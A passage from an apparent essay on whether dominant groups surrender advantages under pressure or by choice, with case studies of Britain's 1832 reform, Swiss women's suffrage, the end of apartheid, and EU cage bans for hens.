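Lizzeri and Persico explain the reform without relying on a threat. In their model, politicians can spend public money on favours for particular voters or on public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water. When few people can vote, favours to swing voters are the cheaper way to win, and even members of the elite get nothing if their votes are not worth buying.

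In a hypothetical electorate of 100 men, 40 of them swing voters, a politician with £1,000 can give each swing voter favours worth £25 or provide a water supply worth £12 to each voter. The favours are the better way to win over the swing voters, who decide the election. If the electorate grows to 400, including 160 swing voters, the same budget buys each swing voter a favour worth only about £6, and the water supply becomes the better choice. Of the original 100 voters, 60 are now £12 better off and 40 are £13 worse off. A majority of the old electorate therefore has a selfish reason to let other people vote.

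Public goods were becoming more valuable because industrial towns were growing fast and were very unhealthy. In the 1830s, life expectancy in the large provincial cities was only 29 years. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831–32, and diseases that began in poor districts spread to rich ones. Lizzeri and Persico argue that middle-class townspeople, some of whom could already vote, wanted a political system that would deal with these conditions.

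Later events fit their account fairly well. Local governments' share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, filtered water and better roads. Voters also became much more loyal to one party after 1832. Before then, a man who had voted Tory was almost as likely to vote Whig next time as to vote Tory again. The change suggests that voters were choosing between programmes and not just selling their votes.

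But the results of a reform don't prove why people passed it. Basu and colleagues think that spending on public goods was a consequence of giving new groups the vote, not the reason for it. Cholera reached England only in the autumn of 1831, after the Commons had backed reform in March, so the epidemic can't explain that vote, though politicians could have been worried about dirty water and bad drains before then.

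Lizzeri and Persico call this kind of reform voluntary in the sense that nobody forces the elite to act. The elite act because most of them do better under the new system, and their values play no part. Lizzeri and Persico present their model as a complement to the fear explanation and accept that the threat of violence helped.

### Telling the explanations apart

If fear drove reform, Parliament should have acted during unrest, lost interest in calm periods, and rewarded the people who could revolt. If the elite wanted public goods, unrest would not have been necessary, and reform should have led to more spending on sanitation without more help for the poor. The unrest of 1830–32 fits the fear explanation, while the fall in poor relief and the growth of local spending fit the public-goods explanation.

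The 1850s are a better test because the two explanations predict different outcomes. Cholera killed 62,000 people in 1848–49 and another 20,000 in 1853–54, so demand for clean water should have been at its strongest. The Whig politician Lord John Russell tried several times that decade to extend the vote to better-off workers, but the Commons was mostly hostile. The historian Stephen Lee, quoted by Acemoglu and Robinson, says that it "saw no need for it". Parliament passed the next Reform Act in 1867, after an economic slump and riots in Hyde Park. This timing supports the explanation based on fear of unrest, although a wider national franchise may have seemed less urgent after Parliament reformed town government in 1835.

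Basu and colleagues warn against relying on individual reforms, because studying only the successful ones tends to exaggerate short-term causes such as riots. They used Commons votes from 1830 to 1918, on both failed and successful proposals, to estimate what share of men each MP wanted to enfranchise. From the 1840s to the 1910s, Liberals (the successors of the Whigs) wanted a share more than 50 percentage points higher than otherwise similar Conservatives did. Basu and colleagues explain this gap mainly by electoral interest, since the new voters were more likely to vote Liberal.

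They also found that MPs from very unequal constituencies wanted a share 10 to 20 points lower than MPs from very equal ones. In the original fear model, inequality makes revolt more attractive, so the elite finds it harder to avoid extending the vote. Both findings can be true if inequality frightened the country's leaders while making individual MPs more worried about higher taxes.

This evidence suggests conscience played only a small role, but Acemoglu and Robinson dismiss it too quickly. They argue that changing values can't explain the timing of reform, because the ideas of Rousseau and Paine were widely known by the early nineteenth century, yet Sweden and Germany became democratic much later than Britain and France. But people can disapprove of something for a long time before they act, as they did with slavery. Whig leaders had also wanted limited reform long before the Swing riots,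 so the riots may explain why they won the 1831 election but not why they had a reform policy.

Aidt and Franck describe the Whigs' motives for reform as partly ideological and partly selfish, because the Whigs expected the "respectable" property owners they favoured to support Whig rule. Grey consistently opposed votes for all men. The Lords had even less claim to have acted on principle, since they gave way only when the king was ready to create enough new peers to outvote them.

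### Who was still left out

After 1832, 123 constituencies still had fewer than 1,000 voters, and bribery and intimidation continued. Parliament did not introduce the secret ballot until 1872. The Act of 1867 made working-class men the majority of voters in the towns, but farm labourers, whose riots had helped to elect the reformers in 1831, did not get the vote until 1884. Even then, only around 55% of men could vote. Parliament extended the vote to all men and most women over 30 in 1918, and to younger women in 1928.

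Acemoglu and Robinson think British women won the vote mostly because attitudes to women had changed, not because of fear of revolution. Suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but they never seriously threatened to overthrow the government. Giving women the vote also had little effect on how much the rich would have to give the poor.

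## Swiss men vote on women's suffrage, 1959 to 1990

British women won the vote after a campaign that included bombs, so it is hard to tell how freely Parliament acted. Swiss campaigners used no such violence, and Swiss men decided the matter in national votes by secret ballot, so a man could vote no without fear of punishment. Letting women vote would roughly halve the weight of each man's vote. The change would also be hard to reverse, since women would take part in any later vote on excluding them again.

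### The two national votes

Both houses of the Swiss parliament approved women's suffrage in June 1958, according to Swissinfo. But changing the constitution also required a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons, Switzerland's states. Only men could vote, and they rejected the change on 1 February 1959 and approved it on 7 February 1971, according to *1959 Swiss referendums* and Wikipedia's *1971 Swiss women's suffrage referendum*.

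| | 1959 | 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 323,727 (33.1%) | 621,109 (65.7%) |
| No | 654,939 (66.9%) | 323,882 (34.3%) |
| Turnout | 66.7% | 57.7% |

In 1959 only three cantons voted yes, all French-speaking. In 1971 support ranged from 91% in Geneva to under 29% in Appenzell Innerrhoden, a small rural canton in the north-east. The Geneva figure comes from the results that Surf Wiki's *1971 Swiss women's suffrage referendum* reproduces, and the Appenzell Innerrhoden figure comes from Le News' *Swiss fact some Swiss women had to wait until 1991 to vote* (2017).

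The number of no votes halved while turnout fell, so some opponents may have stayed at home. Younger voters probably account for part of the change, but they can't explain all of it. Even if a quarter of the men who voted in 1971 had been too young to vote in 1959, and all of them voted yes, older men would still have cast about 385,000 yes votes. That is about 61,000 more than all the yes votes in 1959. Tens of thousands of older men must therefore have changed their minds, or voted yes after not voting the first time.

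### Why it took so long

Swiss men were slow to share power even with their own wives and daughters. They gave women the vote 53 years after Germany and 27 years after France, according to Legal Anthology's *The Protection of Political Rights for Woman in the Swiss Cantons*. Studer (2003), in *Universal Suffrage and Direct Democracy*, counts close to a hundred national, cantonal and local votes before women could vote everywhere.

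The usual explanation for the delay is direct democracy. In most countries a parliament could give women the vote, but in Switzerland the male voters had to agree. Horizons' *Democratic participation doesn’t always promote equality* (2026) describes this as a paradox, because the people who already have a right decide whether others get it too.

Politicians were also responsible for the delay. Studer cites the historian Yvonne Voegeli, who found that before the Second World War only eight cantonal and local proposals reached the voters, while governments and parliaments stopped twelve. In 1919 the national parliament asked the government to look into women's suffrage. The government reported in 1951 that the question was not yet pressing.

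The general strike of November 1918 was the nearest thing to a threat, and it seems to have hurt the cause of women's suffrage. Its leaders listed political equality for women second among their nine demands. The authorities broke the strike in three days, and opponents could then associate women's suffrage with Bolshevism. Governments elsewhere in Europe gave women the vote to help stabilise their democracies after the war, but Swiss leaders saw no need to. Studer argues that no party or government had to seek women's support because the political system had been stable since 1848.

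Living with the men who could vote may have made women less forceful. Studer writes that many leading campaigners had influential husbands, fathers or brothers, and that the authorities regularly consulted women's groups about welfare. These women already had some influence, which they could lose by seeming radical. In 1929 they presented a petition with 170,400 women's signatures and 78,800 men's, according to the Swiss Federal Archives' *Women's suffrage in Switzerland*. That was enough men to force a national vote, but the suffrage association never tried to do so.

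Polls between 1952 and 1955 showed that most women in Geneva, Basel and Zurich wanted the vote. Men could nevertheless tell themselves that women did not want it, and in 1959 they rejected women's suffrage nationally. A man could love his wife and still think that politics was for men, as Niebuhr's view of groups would predict.

### What changed between the votes

Vaud and Neuchâtel gave women the vote in cantonal elections in 1959, Geneva did so in 1960, and six more cantons followed between 1966 and 1970, according to Le News' *Swiss women granted right to vote 50 years ago* (2021). Members of the national parliament could now point to Swiss women who voted and had not lost their "femininity", as opponents had feared they would.

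Women's lives were also changing. More of them had paid jobs, families were smaller, and by 1971 about a sixth of Swiss women were taking the contraceptive pill. These changes probably made men more willing to share the vote, but women's suffrage also changed how women lived. Slotwinski and Stutzer (2022) found that women who grew up with it were more likely to work and invested more in their education, partly because the vote changed men's attitudes to women's roles.

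The campaign became bolder. In 1957 almost all the women's organisations, including Catholic ones, formed a coalition that put the human rights argument ahead of the older one that women voters would be useful to the state. In November 1968 a young woman seized the microphone at the suffrage association's anniversary celebration in Zurich and told the audience there was nothing to celebrate.

The government gave campaigners an opportunity when it sought to join the European Convention on Human Rights with a reservation that would let Switzerland keep denying women the vote. On 1 March 1969 about 5,000 people marched on Bern, the capital, in protest, though the suffrage association refused to take part. The upper house of parliament rejected the government's plan, and by December the government had drafted a new suffrage amendment. Both houses approved it unanimously in 1970.

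This was a demand in Douglass's sense. It embarrassed the government and explains why men voted again in 1971, but not why they voted yes. An individual voter had nothing to fear from the marchers or from the Council of Europe, which oversees the convention.

### Did experience or persuasion change men's minds?

*Essays on democratisation and incumbency effects* (Hofstetter, 2020) tests whether local experience of women's suffrage made men more willing to accept it nationally. Between 1959 and 1971, support rose 10.3 percentage points more in municipalities whose canton had introduced some form of local women's suffrage than elsewhere. But the cantons that acted early may have been changing faster anyway.

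Hofstetter therefore also compared eight cantons where men had narrowly approved or rejected local women's suffrage, with a yes vote between 47% and about 52%. The difference there was 6.2 points. This comparison is fairer but still shaky, because only three of the eight approved, and one of those, Thurgau, let women vote only on education policy. Another, Aargau, did not hold its cantonal vote until 1971, so men there had little or no time to see how women's suffrage worked.

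Local suffrage raised support most where men had been sceptical. Among municipalities with a yes vote of 30% to 60% in 1959, the increase was about 8 points where the majority had voted against and about 3 where it had voted in favour. Hofstetter found little sign that changes in party strength, local spending or women's employment explained the effect. Perhaps sceptics saw that nothing terrible had happened. Even the larger estimate of 10.3 points is less than a third of the national rise, so most of the change must have had other causes.

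Religion may have influenced how men voted. *How Vatican II influenced female enfranchisement* (Koukal, 2017) compared Catholic and Protestant municipalities using votes from 1919 to 1984. Support for women's suffrage rose in Catholic places relative to Protestant ones after the Second Vatican Council of 1962–65, at which Catholic bishops modernised the Church's teaching. The council did not change how much power a Catholic man would lose by sharing the vote, so this is the clearest evidence that persuasion worked. However, Catholic opinion may already have been shifting before the council, since Catholic women's groups had joined the campaign by 1957.

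Self-interest still mattered. Koukal and Eichenberger (2017), in *Explaining a Paradox of Democracy*, also compared places over time, using votes in which men decided whether to include women. Their results suggest that strong local direct democracy made men more eager to share the vote but also meant that they gave up more power by sharing it. A man who votes directly on local taxes loses more influence by sharing that vote than one who only helps to elect a council. Which effect was stronger depended on the circumstances of the vote.

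### What men stood to gain

In *Forging the Franchise* (2018), political scientist Dawn Teele explains women's suffrage mainly by party advantage. She argues that politicians who face strong competition extend the vote when they expect women to support them, and that a well-organised women's movement can make that support seem more likely. Her explanation does not depend on fear of revolution, which may have influenced the British elite in 1832.

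This theory explains the behavior of parliaments better than that of millions of individual voters. It also does not easily explain the unanimous vote of 1970, because the parties could not all gain at one another's expense. Once reform looked likely, however, no party would have wanted to offend its future voters. Among ordinary men, party loyalty may have held reform back. Hofstetter notes that many people expected women to vote further left than men, which gave conservatives a reason to vote no. In fact, women's suffrage moved local politics to the right.

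In *Women's Liberation: What's in It for Men?* (2009), economists Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt suggest a more personal motive to explain why male legislators in nineteenth-century Britain and America gave married women property rights long before women could vote. In their model, a man loses some control over his household when wives gain rights. But he also wants his daughters' husbands to treat them well and his grandchildren to be well educated, and mothers with more say at home spend more on their children's schooling. As education becomes more valuable, these benefits can outweigh his loss of control.

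Education was becoming more important in Switzerland in the 1960s, so the timing roughly fits, but the order of the reforms fits less well. Husbands remained the legal heads of their households until 1988, seventeen years after men had shared the national vote. Men who mainly wanted to protect their daughters from bad husbands would be expected to change marriage law first. If family feeling was the main motive, the case is less encouraging for people with no relatives among the powerful.

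Whatever their reasons, most of the men who voted in 1971 gave up a monopoly on voting that they could safely have kept. Some may have wanted to avoid arguments at home, and a defender of the pressure account could call that pressure. But wives and daughters could complain in 1959 too, and the ballot was secret both times. I think the vote is strong evidence that a dominant group can give up a harmful advantage without a threat, though only after decades of being asked.

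### The last canton

The 1971 amendment let women vote in national elections but left cantonal and local voting rights to the cantons. Most cantons had extended those rights to women by 1972. Appenzell Ausserrhoden did so by a narrow vote in April 1989, which left Appenzell Innerrhoden as the only canton that still excluded women. Its men voted by a show of hands at an open-air assembly, and they refused women the vote in 1973, 1982 and April 1990, according to Swissinfo's *Appenzell Inner Rhoden women celebrate 25 years of the vote*.

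Men voted by raising their hands in front of their neighbours, so these votes may understate private support for reform. But fewer than 29% of the canton's voters had said yes in the secret national ballot of 1971, so social pressure was probably not the main obstacle.

Theresa Rohner, who lived in the canton, had already complained to the Federal Court, Switzerland's highest. The court waited for the assembly's decision in April 1990. The men dismissed the proposal in 28 seconds, according to the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, a German political foundation. About a hundred men and women then asked the court to step in, and Rohner received anonymous threats by telephone.

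The court had turned down such requests before. In the 1880s it called the lawyer Emilie Kempin-Spyri's argument that "Swiss" included women "something as novel as it is bold", and in 1957 it rejected a complaint from 1,414 women. But in 1981 Swiss voters amended the constitution to include a clause on equal rights for men and women. On 27 November 1990 the court ruled that this clause took priority over the cantons' freedom to set their own voting rules. As Legal Anthology explains, the court held that "citizens" in the canton's constitution now had to include women, with immediate effect.

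Swiss men gave women the national vote in 1971, ten years before the country adopted the equality clause, so women had a say in the rule that later overcame the last holdouts. Beat Graf, the head of the local administration, told TIME that he was relieved by the ruling. Women first attended the assembly as voters in April 1991 and made up about half of the 4,000 people there. The Los Angeles Times reported that one speaker criticised the ruling as "outside interference".

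## The end of white minority rule in South Africa, 1976 to 1994

White South Africans faced a much harder decision than Swiss men, who shared the vote with their own wives and daughters. The people white South Africans excluded outnumbered them by about six to one and could vote them out of power for good. They gave up minority rule after years of strikes, township revolts and sanctions, which seems to be good evidence for the pressure account, but they had not been defeated. The army and police could probably have kept the government in office for years longer, and in 1992 most white voters backed negotiations in a referendum.

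### What whites stood to lose

The National Party won power in 1948 and built apartheid, a system of racial separation, on top of older discriminatory laws. Those laws set aside about 13% of the land for Africans, who made up roughly three-quarters of the population. Africans needed a pass to live in a city and could not vote for the national parliament.

The political scientist Elisabeth Wood explains in *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000) how these rules made employers richer. A black worker fired for slacking or union activity could lose his pass, and then had to leave the city. Wood calls South Africa an "oligarchic society", one in which employers earn more than they would in a free labour market because the state coerces their workers. Rich people in any country may fear that poor voters will tax them, but South African employers also had to fear that voters would end this coercion.

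Gold mining depended most on coercion. Lodge (1994) notes in *South Africa* that the price of gold was fixed and the ore was poor, so until the 1940s the mines could prosper only with huge numbers of cheap migrant workers. By 1945 manufacturing had overtaken mining, and factories needed more skilled labour. Lowenberg (1997), in *Why South Africa's Apartheid Economy Failed*, argues that this shift made apartheid steadily more wasteful, because black schools left the country short of skills and labour rules kept workers out of the jobs where they would have been most productive. By the 1980s many manufacturers had less to lose from reform than mine owners did fifty years earlier, but white civil servants and unskilled workers still had a great deal to lose.

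### From Soweto to the election

Black workers began a wave of strikes in the early 1970s. In June 1976 police in Soweto, outside Johannesburg, shot schoolchildren who were protesting against lessons in Afrikaans, and unrest spread across the country. The government responded with repression and limited reforms. It legalised black trade unions in 1979, and workers used them to demand the vote as well as higher pay.

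A new constitution in 1984 gave the Indian and mixed-race minorities their own chambers of parliament but still excluded Africans. The townships revolted that September. By 1985 the security forces had lost control of some townships, according to South African History Online's *The Road to Vula, July 1985*. The African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, had a guerrilla army, but when the revolt began it was carrying out fewer attacks than the year before. Most of the pressure therefore came from strikes, boycotts and street protests. In 1986 the government imposed a severe state of emergency and arrested tens of thousands of activists.

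Many people expected President P. W. Botha to announce major reforms in a speech on 15 August 1985, but he refused. The rand collapsed, the stock exchange suspended trading and foreign banks declined to renew their loans, as the political scientist James Hamill (2020) recounts. Botha's government then began secret talks with Nelson Mandela, the imprisoned ANC leader. The Conversation's *FW de Klerk made a speech 30 years ago that ended apartheid* (2020) describes other talks in the late 1980s, in which intelligence officials met ANC leaders in Switzerland and Afrikaner academics met them in Britain.

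Botha had a stroke in January 1989, and F. W. de Klerk became president that September. On 2 February 1990 de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC and promised to release Mandela. About 14,000 people died in political violence over the next four years while the parties negotiated. They agreed on an interim constitution in November 1993, and the ANC won 63% of the vote in the election of April 1994.

### How revolt could change what business wanted

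Wood argues that the revolt worked through the economy. Strikes, boycotts and the government's efforts to suppress them cut profits and discouraged investment. Once these losses exceeded what employers gained from coercing workers, many business leaders came to prefer a settlement. They pressed the government to negotiate, which strengthened its moderates against its hardliners. Meanwhile, the revolt had made the ANC's leaders essential to any lasting settlement.

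The government could contain the revolt by force but not end it, so the losses kept growing. Wood claims that without sustained protest the transition would not have happened "when it did, as it did". That claim leaves open whether whites would have given up minority rule later for some other reason.

*Un camino insurgente a la democracia* (Wood, 2001), the Spanish version of an article on the same argument, draws on economic data and interviews with insurgent leaders, business representatives and officials. It compares South Africa with El Salvador, which had less industry and fewer ethnic divisions but also moved to democracy after a long revolt. Wood infers that the revolts were the common cause. But the end of the Cold War also weakened the foreign allies of both rebel movements just before the settlements. The South African interviews date from 1997 to 1999, when businessmen had good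 reason to remember themselves as early supporters of democracy.

*Distribution, investment, and employment in South Africa* (Heintz, 2000) supports the first step, from revolt to lower investment. Heintz combined yearly figures for strikes, detentions without trial and the prison population into an index of unrest, then estimated how unrest, profits, economic growth and the cost of capital affected investment in seven industries from 1970 to 1993. Heintz estimates that between the early 1970s and 1985–92, rising unrest lowered the yearly growth of the capital stock by 4.6 percentage points, falling profits by 2.3 points and slower economic growth by 1.8.

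These estimates are less reliable than they look. The index is the same for all seven industries, so it contains only about twenty separate yearly values. Detentions and imprisonment also measure government repression as well as the strength of resistance. Foreign sanctions intensified during the worst unrest, and because Heintz has no separate measure of them, the index probably picks up some of their effect. Investment also began falling sharply in the mid-1970s, years before the township revolt.

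Business opinion did change. On 13 September 1985, less than a month after Botha's speech, Gavin Relly led a group of businessmen to Zambia to meet the ANC. Relly chaired Anglo American, the mining company that dominated the economy. According to Financial Mail's *When Anglo met the ANC in Lusaka* (2022), he had concluded that black leaders saw piecemeal reform as tinkering and would respond only to real negotiations over power. Anglo also wanted to talk the ANC out of socialism. Michael Spicer, an Anglo director, later admitted that the company had acted from self-interest, though "one would hope it was enlightened self-interest". Even after the meeting, Anglo dismissed tens of thousands of striking black miners in 1987.

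Wood's argument is weakest at its last step, where business influences the government. Botha denounced Relly's group as traitors and was openly hostile to English-speaking business. The National Party depended more on Afrikaner farmers, officials and workers than on mining executives, and it held out for more than four years after the meeting in Zambia. Even Anglo was divided, since Relly's predecessor, Harry Oppenheimer, disliked the trip. The economic damage may have influenced ministers more than the businessmen's arguments did, because a shrinking economy left the government with less money for police, soldiers and white schools.

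### How much sanctions cost

South Africa was very vulnerable to foreign lenders by 1985. Its foreign liabilities had reached nearly 70% of its gross domestic product (GDP), according to Coulibaly's *Effects of Financial Autarky and Integration* (2005). Over 60% of these liabilities were loans, and 70% of the loans were due within a year. Foreign lenders could therefore demand repayment of roughly 30% of GDP within a year by refusing to renew their loans.

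Of the 350 to 400 American companies with direct investments in South Africa in January 1984, only 136 remained by mid-1988. Estimates of the lost capital vary, partly because they measure different things:

| Source of estimate | Period | What it measured | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| US General Accounting Office | January 1985 to June 1989 | Capital that left | $10.8 billion |
| International Monetary Fund | 1985 to 1991 | Foreign investment forgone | $8 billion |
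| Trust Bank, a South African bank | 1985 to 1990 | Loans and direct investment forgone | nearly $14 billion |

Coulibaly believes that financial isolation did serious harm. During the sanctions of 1985–93, investment was on average 25.6% lower than it would have been if it had kept growing at its earlier rate, and output per worker was 9.5% lower. But Heintz attributes much of the fall in investment in nearly the same years to unrest, and Coulibaly accepts that political instability is another possible explanation. Adding the two effects together would count some of the same losses twice.

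A rough calculation suggests that the missing foreign money explains only part of the loss. Coulibaly equates the International Monetary Fund's estimate with 3% of GDP a year for seven years, or 21% of one year's GDP in total. If the country's capital stock was worth two and a half years of GDP, the missing investment would have made it about 8% larger by 1991. If 1% more capital raises output by 0.4%, a common assumption, output would have been only about 3% higher by then, and less before that. The rest of the 9.5% would have to come from other causes, such as trade sanctions, unrest or the fall in the gold price.

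That is consistent with Lowenberg's view that apartheid collapsed mainly under its own inefficiency. But he also argues that apartheid made the economy more dependent on foreign capital, which would have made the banks' withdrawal more damaging. The decade before 1994 was South Africa's worst for growth since the Second World War. *Policy change and economic growth* attributes this to a combination of sanctions, instability and poor economic policy.

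Wood treats sanctions as a result of the revolt and its repression, and the timing supports this. American banks withdrew about $1 billion in the first half of 1985, while the townships were in revolt, and many of the bankers were probably protecting their money rather than acting on principle. However, foreign campaigners had spent decades turning opinion against apartheid. Without them, the uprising alone probably would not have led 23 American states and 79 cities to take economic measures against South Africa by the end of 1988.

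### Why de Klerk moved in 1990

When the National Party chose de Klerk as leader in February 1989, many people saw him as the most conservative of the four candidates. In the election that September he attacked the liberal Democratic Party for wanting to negotiate with the ANC, but five months later he announced that he would negotiate with it too.

President de Klerk explained the timing of his decision to lift the bans on political organisations in his February 1990 speech to parliament, *Address by the State President, Mr FW de Klerk, DMS* (de Klerk, 1990). He said that upheaval in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had weakened the organisations, that they no longer posed the same threat, and that the police were confident they could fight violence without the bans. He had an obvious reason to reassure white listeners that he was acting from strength. But the revolt had indeed peaked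 several years earlier, so the government made its largest concession when the immediate danger was lower.

Fear can still explain this if de Klerk was thinking about future danger. "Everything we do, we do to avoid revolution," he said. Hamill writes that de Klerk wanted to avoid the mistake of the white government in neighbouring Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, which had waited until it was too weak to get good terms. The white share of South Africa's population had fallen from about a fifth in the early 1950s to around 13% by 1990. De Klerk also thought that the older ANC leaders would be easier to deal with than the young militants who would replace them.

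The end of the Cold War also made giving up power less risky for whites. According to The Conversation, De Klerk later explained that the fall of the Berlin Wall in November 1989 had reduced Soviet influence on the ANC and made compromise more likely. Whites therefore had less reason to think they would lose their property under majority rule.

Some evidence also suggests a change in moral conviction. The Dutch Reformed Church, to which most Afrikaners belonged, had once defended apartheid on biblical grounds. In 1986 its synod rejected that defence and opened membership to all races, and some members left to found a whites-only church. Hamill notes that by 1989 Afrikaner universities and the Broederbond, a secret society of leading Afrikaners, were discussing what should replace apartheid.

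But these institutions had supported apartheid while it seemed to work, and most turned against it only when it was clearly failing. Hamill thinks de Klerk changed his mind for practical rather than moral reasons, and de Klerk continued to describe apartheid as an honourable idea that had gone wrong. The loss of faith may have mattered more among ordinary whites than among leaders, because conscripts are harder to persuade to risk their lives for a system that their church has stopped defending.

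Botha had faced the same economic decline and a more dangerous revolt, yet he stopped short of legalising the ANC. Hamill believes South Africa's history in the 1990s would have been very different if Botha had stayed in office. If that is right, the pressure made reform likely but did not determine when it would come or who would offer it.

### Did white voters consent?

The Conservative Party, which wanted to keep apartheid, pointed out that de Klerk had no mandate for negotiations. After it won a previously safe National Party seat in February 1992, he called a referendum of white voters. On 17 March they voted on whether to continue the reforms he had begun in 1990, which aimed at a new constitution through negotiation. About 69% voted yes, on a turnout of around 85%.

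The ballot was secret, as in Switzerland, but Swiss men could reject women's suffrage without any consequences for the country. White South Africans had good reason to expect new sanctions, renewed revolt and possibly civil war if most of them voted no, and the yes campaign warned them about isolation and economic ruin. A voter who disliked majority rule could easily have decided that the consequences of a no vote would be worse.

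The 1992 referendum result may not show that many white voters had changed their minds. The Conservative Party won 31.5% of the white vote in the 1989 election, and 31.3% voted no in the referendum. The National Party and the Democratic Party together won 68% in 1989, almost exactly the share that voted yes in 1992. Some people surely switched in each direction, but judging by the totals, most National Party voters seem to have simply followed their leader from refusing to talk to the ANC to negotiating with it.

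Fear of the black majority does not explain the regional pattern very well. In Cape Town and Durban, about 85% voted yes. The only region where most voted no was around Pietersburg in the far north, where Africans greatly outnumbered whites. If being outnumbered made whites readier to compromise, support there should have been among the highest. However, the region's white farmers depended on cheap black labour and had more to lose, so the comparison can't separate the effects of fear and self-interest.

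White voters also gave up more than they had approved in the 1992 referendum. The National Party's plan of September 1991 included an elaborate power-sharing system that would have protected white influence. Hamill writes that the interim constitution of 1993 fell well short of this plan, and whites never voted on it in a referendum. They did consent to negotiations in 1992, but many probably saw them as the least bad option.

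### What whites kept

Wood describes the settlement as a bargain in which the ANC gained political power but accepted a market economy. Rich whites accepted democracy in return for constitutional protection of their existing wealth. Under the interim constitution, the government could take property only for public purposes and had to pay compensation. The Marxist writer Alex Callinicos explains that every party that won at least 5% of the vote would also share in a coalition government for five years. In 1992 Joe Slovo, a leader of the South African Communist Party, had proposed "sunset clauses" that would provide for temporary power-sharing and protect the jobs and pensions of existing officials. The interim constitution protected civil servants' pensions, gave them some job security, and promised amnesty for political crimes.

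These terms did for whites some of what compensation had done for British slave owners. But they cannot explain why the government started negotiating, because de Klerk legalised the ANC before it had agreed to any of them. At that point he could only hope to win the terms, and his speech listed minority rights and private enterprise among his aims.

The guarantees probably mattered more in completing the settlement. White officials, soldiers and police could have wrecked the election, and many of them had more to fear from a new government than company directors did. Pensions and amnesty gave them a reason not to fight. Constand Viljoen, a former head of the armed forces with thousands of potential fighters behind him, considered an uprising but took part in the election after the ANC agreed to consider an Afrikaner homeland.

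Whites also had to believe that the ANC would keep its promises once it controlled parliament, so the commitment problem was the reverse of Britain's in 1832. The negotiators therefore listed 34 principles that the final constitution had to respect and had a new Constitutional Court check that it did. The court rejected the first version in September 1996 and approved a revised one that December.

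White wealth was probably a stronger safeguard than the court. The new government needed investment, taxes and skilled staff, and whites with money could take it abroad. White property remained safe even after the National Party left the coalition in 1996, three years before the guaranteed period of power-sharing ended. Employers did have to give something up. Nattrass notes in *Post-apartheid democracy and growth* that new labour policies made workers more expensive to employ.

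Critics think the ANC gave up too much to secure the transfer of power. Klein (2011), in *Democracy Born in Chains*, argues that it sacrificed demands for economic justice to get a smooth transition. IBW21's *The Mandela Years in Power* calls the settlement an "intra-elite economic deal" that made poverty and inequality worse for most people. The critics may be right that the ANC could have won better terms, but a settlement that threatened white property would have given more whites a reason to resist. Under the settlement it accepted, many black South Africans who gained the vote in 1994 remained landless. The new government planned to transfer 30% of white-owned farmland within five years but had transferred only about 1% by 1999.

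## Farmed animals, who cannot organise or bargain

Black South Africans could strike, boycott shops and make townships ungovernable, but farmed animals can do none of this. Although a sow may bite and a hen may escape, animals can't coordinate, make demands or offer to stop resisting in return for better treatment. If people give up any of what they gain from farming animals, the pressure or change of heart has to come from humans. Few of them are strictly third parties, since almost everyone who buys cheap eggs or meat shares in the advantage.

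People slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data. That is roughly eleven for every person alive, and most were chickens. The total grew by 1.85% in a year, more than twice as fast as the human population. It has been rising for 60 years, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*. These figures leave out fish, which the United Nations counts by weight, and the male chicks that egg hatcheries kill because they will never lay eggs.

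### Europe's cages

In 1999 the European Union agreed to ban battery cages, the bare wire cages that then held most of its laying hens, from January 2012. Farmers could switch to barns, free range or "enriched" cages, which have a nest, a perch, some litter and at least 750 square centimetres per hen (Ferguson, 2021, *Unconstrained Trade*). The old cages allowed about 550, so a hen in an enriched cage gained an area about a third the size of a sheet of A4 paper. Eggs from enriched cages cost about 7% more to produce, according to WATTAgNet, a poultry industry news site.

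Governments agreed to the cage ban, but farmers were the first to pay for it. A British minister said in December 2011 that the country's producers had invested about £400 million, or £25 per hen (Parallel Parliament, 2011). Farmers could also sell their old cages to any buyer. Ferguson found that EU exports of poultry equipment to non-EU countries rose around the time of the bans, which suggests that some of the cages were still used for hens elsewhere.

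Campaigners then tried to get rid of the remaining cages. They collected 1.4 million signatures on a petition covering hens, rabbits, ducks, calves, sows and several other animals, according to the European Commission's *ECI ‘End the Cage Age’*. In June 2021 the Commission, which drafts EU laws, promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023. It missed the deadline, and in 2024 the campaigners sued. At a hearing in March 2026 the Commission argued that its timetable was indicative, not binding, as The Brussels Times' *Civil society against the Commission* reports.

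The EU's General Court ruled against the Commission on 25 November 2026 but required only an up-to-date timetable. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) points out that this duty lasts only as long as the Commission intends to act, so the Commission could still drop the cage ban.

By then the European Commission had set itself new dates. In its *EU strategy on livestock* (2026), published in July, it promised proposals on laying hens and meat chickens by the end of 2026 and on pigs by the middle of 2027. Animal Equality's *After months of protests, the EU sets a timeline* (2026) credits the group's own monthly protests in Brussels for the timeline, though the lawsuit was under way at the same time. According to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages*, a leaked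 draft gives existing egg farms twelve years to convert. The Commission is due to present the proposal on 9 December 2026, and governments and the European Parliament would then have to approve it.

About 135 million hens, 34.5% of the EU's flock, still lived in enriched cages in 2025. The draft puts the extra production cost at about 0.3 euro cents per egg, including the cost of ending the killing of male chicks. If producers passed on the full cost, a person who eats 200 eggs a year would pay about 60 cents more. A reform this cheap for consumers has taken discouragingly long. However, farmers who still use cages would face costs far above this average, and some bought those cages to comply with the 2012 ban. Few shoppers would notice the extra 60 cents, but these farmers have a strong reason to lobby against another change.

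### What voters accept

In November 2018 Californians voted on Proposition 12, which set minimum space for breeding pigs, calves raised for veal and laying hens. It also banned the sale of pork, veal and eggs from farms elsewhere that did not meet the standard. About 63% voted yes, according to Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded*. Nobody was threatening these voters, and most of them presumably ate the products that the measure would make more expensive.

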